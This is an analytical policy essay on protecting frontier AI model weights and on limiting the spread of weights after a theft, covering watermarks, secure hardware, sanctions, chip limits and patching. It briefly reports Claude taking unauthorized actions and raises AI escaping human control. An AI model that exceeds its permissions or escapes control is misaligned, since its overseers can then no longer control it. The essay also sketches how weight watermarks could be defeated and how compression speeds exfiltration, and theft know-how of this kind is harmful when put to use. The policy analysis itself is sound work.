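Some people who work on AI safety think weight security matters more than almost anything else. They argue that if the leading laboratory can't keep dangerous models from careless actors, its other precautions achieve almost nothing. The only properties that would survive are those a thief wouldn't want to reverse, such as a model's basic willingness to do what its users intend.

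Their critics raise several objections:

- The developer that first trains a dangerous model is the bigger worry, because a thief is always behind. This is true of a model stolen late in its life. But a thief might copy the weights as soon as training ends.
- Responsible developers might keep most of the world's chips, and could use them to defend against whatever the thieves do. That would help against fraud and hacking. It would help less against a pathogen, where a small attack can outrun a large defence.
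- Every company likely to build such a model will deploy it recklessly anyway, so a leak changes little. This is only as strong as its low opinion of the developers, and even then each extra holder is another chance for something to go wrong.
- A model could escape human control inside a perfectly secure laboratory. No amount of protection against thieves would prevent that.

The last objection is the most damaging to the claim that nothing else matters, but the case for weight security still holds. When two problems could each cause a catastrophe, solving one is worth less if the other goes unsolved. If an uncontrolled model had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster whatever thieves did, preventing a leak would matter only in the other half of cases.

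At the other extreme, Muffett expects weight security to become less important over time (*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*). Muffett recalls watching companies and governments fail to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and copied music and films.

These precedents show how hard it is to keep a popular file private permanently. But Unix's owners licensed its source code to many universities and companies, and record labels sold their music to the public, so thousands of people had copies from the start. Developers of closed models don't hand out the weights, and they need to protect them only until comparable open models exist. For the released model in the earlier examples, a six-month delay covers the entire period in which a leak matters, though it would have been nearly useless to a record label.

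### What security costs, and who pays

The main drawback of security is lost time. Brundage writes that no company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months in the main contest between large language models, so one that halved its pace to improve security would soon fall behind. Anthropic's recent effort gives some idea of how much disruption a company can bear. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks, had its product teams pause work on new features, and moved researchers from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to safeguards and security. Some of that effort was for controlling Anthropic's own agents, so it isn't a clean measure of the effort needed to protect weights.

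Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus its own share of the harm. If a laboratory in the example bears a tenth of the harm from theft, stopping the weaker actors is worth about 0.7 units to the laboratory and 6.6 to everyone together. The laboratory would turn down a measure that cost it 2 units, even though it would prevent more than three times that much harm.

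The prospect of a leak widens this gap. If the first thief uses the model to compete with its developer, the developer loses business, so it has a reason to prevent the theft. But if a fourth or fifth holder uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, and nobody may connect the attack to the original theft. Brundage notes that a hacked company might suffer no consequences if the public never hears about the break-in.

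So even a well-run laboratory will probably spend too little on protecting its weights, which is the best argument for the government to pay part of the cost or set requirements. Brundage prefers that the government help pay. Governments and donors could fund confidential computing and publish secure software designs that any laboratory could copy, which would lower the cost for all of them and keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

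### Would secure weights speed up the race?

Better security could have a serious drawback if it made countries and companies race harder to build advanced AI. If a loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is brief and losing does little damage. Secure weights would make that lead last, so each side would have more reason to hurry and less patience for safety work.

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the two extremes of model security. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would spend much on training one, because doing so would bring no profit or military advantage. Whoever first built artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can, might dominate everyone else if theft were impossible. Each improvement in security moves the world a little from the first case towards the second.

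The post then raises a problem for its own argument. If the argument were right, investors should already have been scared off, since the laboratories could not stop a determined state. Yet OpenAI was raising $40 billion at the time. The likely explanation is that theft reduces a developer's income less than the argument assumes. Most thieves don't have the chips to serve millions of customers, law-abiding companies won't buy from them, and the developer soon has a better model to sell. If weak security has discouraged so little investment, strengthening it somewhat probably won't attract much more.

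For governments, the effect might be the opposite. Forethought argues that the United States has a larger real lead if China can't steal its weights, and that a larger lead would let it slow down when the risks are greatest. *AI Security Priorities* likewise warns that a theft could wipe out years of advantage and make racing worse. Both assume that a leader would use its lead to be careful. But the leader might also use it to try to win outright, and China, with no prospect of stealing the result, might speed up or resort to sabotage. Nobody has good evidence on which reaction would be stronger.

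The objection applies much less to security that stops only weaker thieves, because the trade-off between racing and theft becomes serious only at the level needed to stop a superpower. If China can still steal the best American model, its contest with the United States changes little, but North Korea and criminal gangs lose their easiest way to get the model. *Hot Take* also leaves out misuse entirely, and concedes that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

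## What could limit the spread once weights have been stolen?

Nobody can recall a copied file or check that a thief has deleted every copy. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government might handle AI crises in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They concluded that officials would have few options once weights had spread and should therefore put most of their preparation into preventing theft.

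Some options remain, though, and a remedy that only delayed the spread until open-weight models caught up could still prevent much of the harm.

### Marks hidden in the weights

A watermark like Miqu's can help a developer identify a stolen copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested one such mark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The paper is mostly about theft, and shows that thieves could smuggle weights out faster by compressing them far more than engineers normally do.

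The mark is a 128-bit message that records when the developer made the copy and where, such as the data centre or server. To write it, the developer picks weights at random from one layer and nudges each one up or down in a secret pattern. Each nudge equals six times the standard deviation (typical spread) of the layer's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights chosen.

Suppose one bit of the message uses 10,000 weights. Each nudge is then 0.06σ, which is too small to stand out, but someone who knows the pattern can add the nudges together for a total of 600σ. The natural variation in the same weights mostly cancels out when added, leaving only about 100σ, so the mark is about six times as strong as the noise.

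Brown and colleagues also shaped the nudges so that ordinary training would be unlikely to disturb them, and added a code that can correct a few wrong bits. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to remove its safeguards. Fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

The tests did not cover deliberate removal of the mark. Someone with two differently marked copies could compare them to find the weights that differ, or average them to weaken both marks. The tests also used only light fine-tuning, and a thief who compressed the model heavily and then retrained it at length would disturb the weights much more.

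A developer can learn little about secondary proliferation even from a mark that survives. The mark shows where and when the weights left the developer, but every later copy carries the same message, so it can't show whether North Korea or one of its customers published them. The developer also needs the file to read the mark, so it could check a published copy or a seller's sample, but not a copy that its holder keeps private.

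Marking copies of the weights so that leaks can be traced might be more useful to the first thief than to the developer. If the thief gave each operator a differently marked copy, anyone who leaked one would risk being identified.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them inside a tamper-resistant case. Users could send requests and get answers, but the device would have no command for reading out the weights. Before loading a model, the developer would check cryptographically that the device was genuine. If someone tried to break in, the device would erase its contents.

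If the weights were always encrypted outside these devices, a thief who copied the file could not run the model. A thief who stole a whole device would have one working model but could not copy it, so selling the device would mean giving up the model.

No such device exists yet. *AI Security Priorities* puts the complete module several years from production, and cites leading firms' estimates that a case able to resist a state would take 18 months to four years. Devices that guard cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips, but this one would need something close to a full AI processor. Confidential computing is available sooner, but it relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

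The protection also has to be in place before the theft, because weights that a thief already holds in readable form will run on any suitable chips. The proposed module only runs finished models, so it would not protect weights during training, when a theft would give the longest lead. Customers could still distill the model from its answers.

### Finding out early

The CIA took about a year to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report security incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. It defines an incident as anything that weakens the developer's pre-release case that a model is acceptable for national security. A developer might not yet have made that case for an internal model, so the rule could fail to cover the most damaging thefts.

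Early warning matters because the stolen weights may spend their first weeks on the thief's ordinary servers, where another intelligence service might be able to delete them. But the service would have to find every copy, and it would never be sure that it had. If there were five copies and it had a 90 percent chance of finding each one (an invented figure), it would have a 59 percent chance of finding them all.

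### Naming the thief

According to *AI Security Priorities*, the US government can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this in public. The accused state can then deny involvement.

A public accusation could also make containment harder, because every spy service and broker would learn where to look for the model. If officials thought the thief was trying to keep the weights to itself, they might do better to confront it privately. Secrecy has little value once a gang has started advertising the model, and publicity might deter some buyers.

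### Threats and sanctions

The United States has not said what it would do to a country that stole weights, and no office is responsible for deciding. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly classified policy and a short public warning. The recommendation concerns theft from American companies, but the government could issue a separate warning against passing stolen weights on.

A warning against transferring the weights would work only if the thief still had something to lose. A country already under the harshest available sanctions for the theft would risk little by selling them. It would therefore make sense to hold back some of the punishment and explicitly threaten to impose it if the thief transfers the weights.

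The United States tried something similar with North Korea. After the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned that it would be held "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone. Eleven months later Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, which US officials later said North Korea had helped to build. The United States kept negotiating with North Korea, and in October 2008 removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The reactor project had begun years before the warning, and a reactor is arguably neither a weapon nor nuclear material. Still, a thief could reasonably conclude that Washington might not carry out a threat when it wanted something else from the same country.

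Punishing a broker is easier. On 24 February 2026, the Treasury and State Departments sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that had bought and resold American hacking tools. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The law, enacted in January 2023, covers foreigners who commit a serious theft of trade secrets or knowingly benefit from one, so it could probably apply to a foreign buyer of stolen weights.

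The sanctions came after the resale, and a Russian broker with Russian customers may have little property that the United States can freeze. Sanctions may have more effect on companies in third countries. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the State Department also sanctioned an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Khan's network shipped goods through the same country, and a seller of weights might need a company there to receive payment or rent servers.

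Washington has given more public attention to punishing distillation. In April 2026 the White House said it was considering ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggested limits on technology exports and diplomatic protests, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. In November a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Similar penalties might deter a company that hopes to sell in America, but they would do little to deter a ransomware gang.

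### Limiting chips

Export controls can't reliably stop a government or a rich gang from getting 16 chips, which are enough to run the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. They have a much better chance of stopping either from getting 16,000.

Limits on access to chips could still slow the spread by shrinking the market for stolen weights. A middle-sized state that wanted to give a stolen model to its whole civil service would pay less for the weights if it couldn't get the chips to run them.

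The government could also restrict the model itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to a particular frontier model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Similar rules might let officials punish a foreign cloud company that knowingly hosted stolen weights. But cloud companies would have trouble recognising stolen weights, because even slight fine-tuning changes the file's digital fingerprint.

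### Helping the thief guard its copy

If a thief can't be made to give up the weights, other countries might prefer that it guard them well. The United States faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American money later paid for fences, detectors and better inventories at nuclear sites, and for civilian work for weapons scientists. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee.

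That programme had three advantages that would be missing here. Moscow openly owned its nuclear material, while a thief would have to admit to a crime before accepting help. Inspectors could weigh uranium and notice if some was missing. Once the uranium had left Kazakhstan, nobody there could use it, whereas a country that handed over a weights file could keep a copy.

Pakistan, which built its nuclear programme partly on stolen centrifuge designs, is a closer parallel. In 2007 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. Pakistan took the equipment and training but would not let Americans see where much of it went, because it feared they wanted to learn where the weapons were. A state with stolen weights would have good reason for the same fear, since an adviser who knew where the servers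 were could help someone destroy them.

General security advice might avoid this problem. RAND has already published its list of SL3 controls, and Russia or North Korea can follow it without talking to anyone. A government friendlier to the thief could also apply pressure. China has more influence in Pyongyang than Washington does, and it has little interest in seeing a frontier model pass from North Korea to criminals who might attack Chinese banks.

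The main objection to helping a thief is that it rewards the theft. A government that expected help afterwards would have less reason not to steal, so any help would probably have to be quiet and limited to keeping others from stealing the weights in turn. This would not work with a gang, because police would try to arrest its members.

### Using the delay

The developer still has a copy of the stolen model and usually has far more chips than the thief. It can use the model to search widely used software for flaws, find many of the ones the thief would find, and report them so they can be fixed.

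Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos, shows how many software flaws defenders can find this way. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

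But publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A rush of patches would therefore protect organisations that update quickly and put slow ones, like WannaCry's victims, at greater risk.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. The Treasury runs it with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urged every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within months, and urged Congress to fund help for the most vulnerable sectors. But CISA, which would do much of the practical work, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, as Horizon reported in June.

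Preparing for biological misuse takes longer. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy plan from a Washington think tank, predicts that biological threats will follow the cyber ones unless developers add safeguards. In six months a government could stockpile masks, require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and expand wastewater testing for new diseases. It could not count on having a vaccine, because nobody would know which pathogen to prepare for, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, a record.

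### Which remedies suit which holder

| Remedy | State that wants secrecy | Seller | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Little use unless someone gets the file | Can trace a sample to the original theft, but also proves that the goods are real | Identifies the model; recalls nothing |
| Approved hardware, if in place before the theft | Strong | Strong, since the file alone is worthless | Strong, for the same reason |
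| Public accusation | May backfire by attracting other thieves | May scare off some buyers | Too late to contain the weights |
| Threats and sanctions | Useful if they punish transfer more than possession | Useful against brokers with money abroad; weak against anonymous gangs | May deter the next thief |
| Limits on chips | Restrict the scale of use | Lower the price for buyers with big plans | Restrict only the largest users |
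| Help with security | Possible if the state will talk | None | None |
| Patching and biological preparation | Useful | Useful | The main remedy left |

A state that wants to keep the weights secret is the most promising case, because it already shares the outside world's interest in containment. A private warning, backed by a penalty that applies only if the state passes the weights on, would strengthen that interest. Someone who wants to sell has the opposite interest, so the best approach is probably to make selling risky by sanctioning brokers and having police officers pose as buyers.

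Patching and biological preparation are useful whatever the thief's motives. They also help if officials have misjudged who has the weights, or if there was no theft.

### What governments have planned

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues worked through three hypothetical emergencies. For an AI system that escapes control, they described a government response that begins in the first 48 hours. For stolen weights, they suggested ways to detect and prevent the theft but gave no plan for after it, noting only that a response might require international coordination among everyone who held the weights. They recommended formal plans with clear triggers, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit, and noted that the government's National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI risks.

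Since then the US government has paid more attention to the problem, but mostly to preventing theft. In November, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the government as "playing catch-up" and named incident response as one of three capacities it needed to build. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These could include sharing intelligence, vetting staff and protecting data centres. The memorandum also made foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection, which could help the government learn who had a stolen model.

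The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from data loss but doesn't use the term again in its public text. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain a plan. The public record is also incomplete because, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government had not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October.

Outside experts still saw a gap in the second half of 2026. In July, *AI Security Priorities* listed model theft among the incidents that mostly fall outside existing response plans, and recommended exercises in which companies and officials practise responding to a theft. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged the US government to treat the security of AI laboratories as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

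Rules elsewhere deal mainly with reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the loss of weights, within five days. California's frontier AI law of 2025, as passed, requires developers to report stolen weights within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury.
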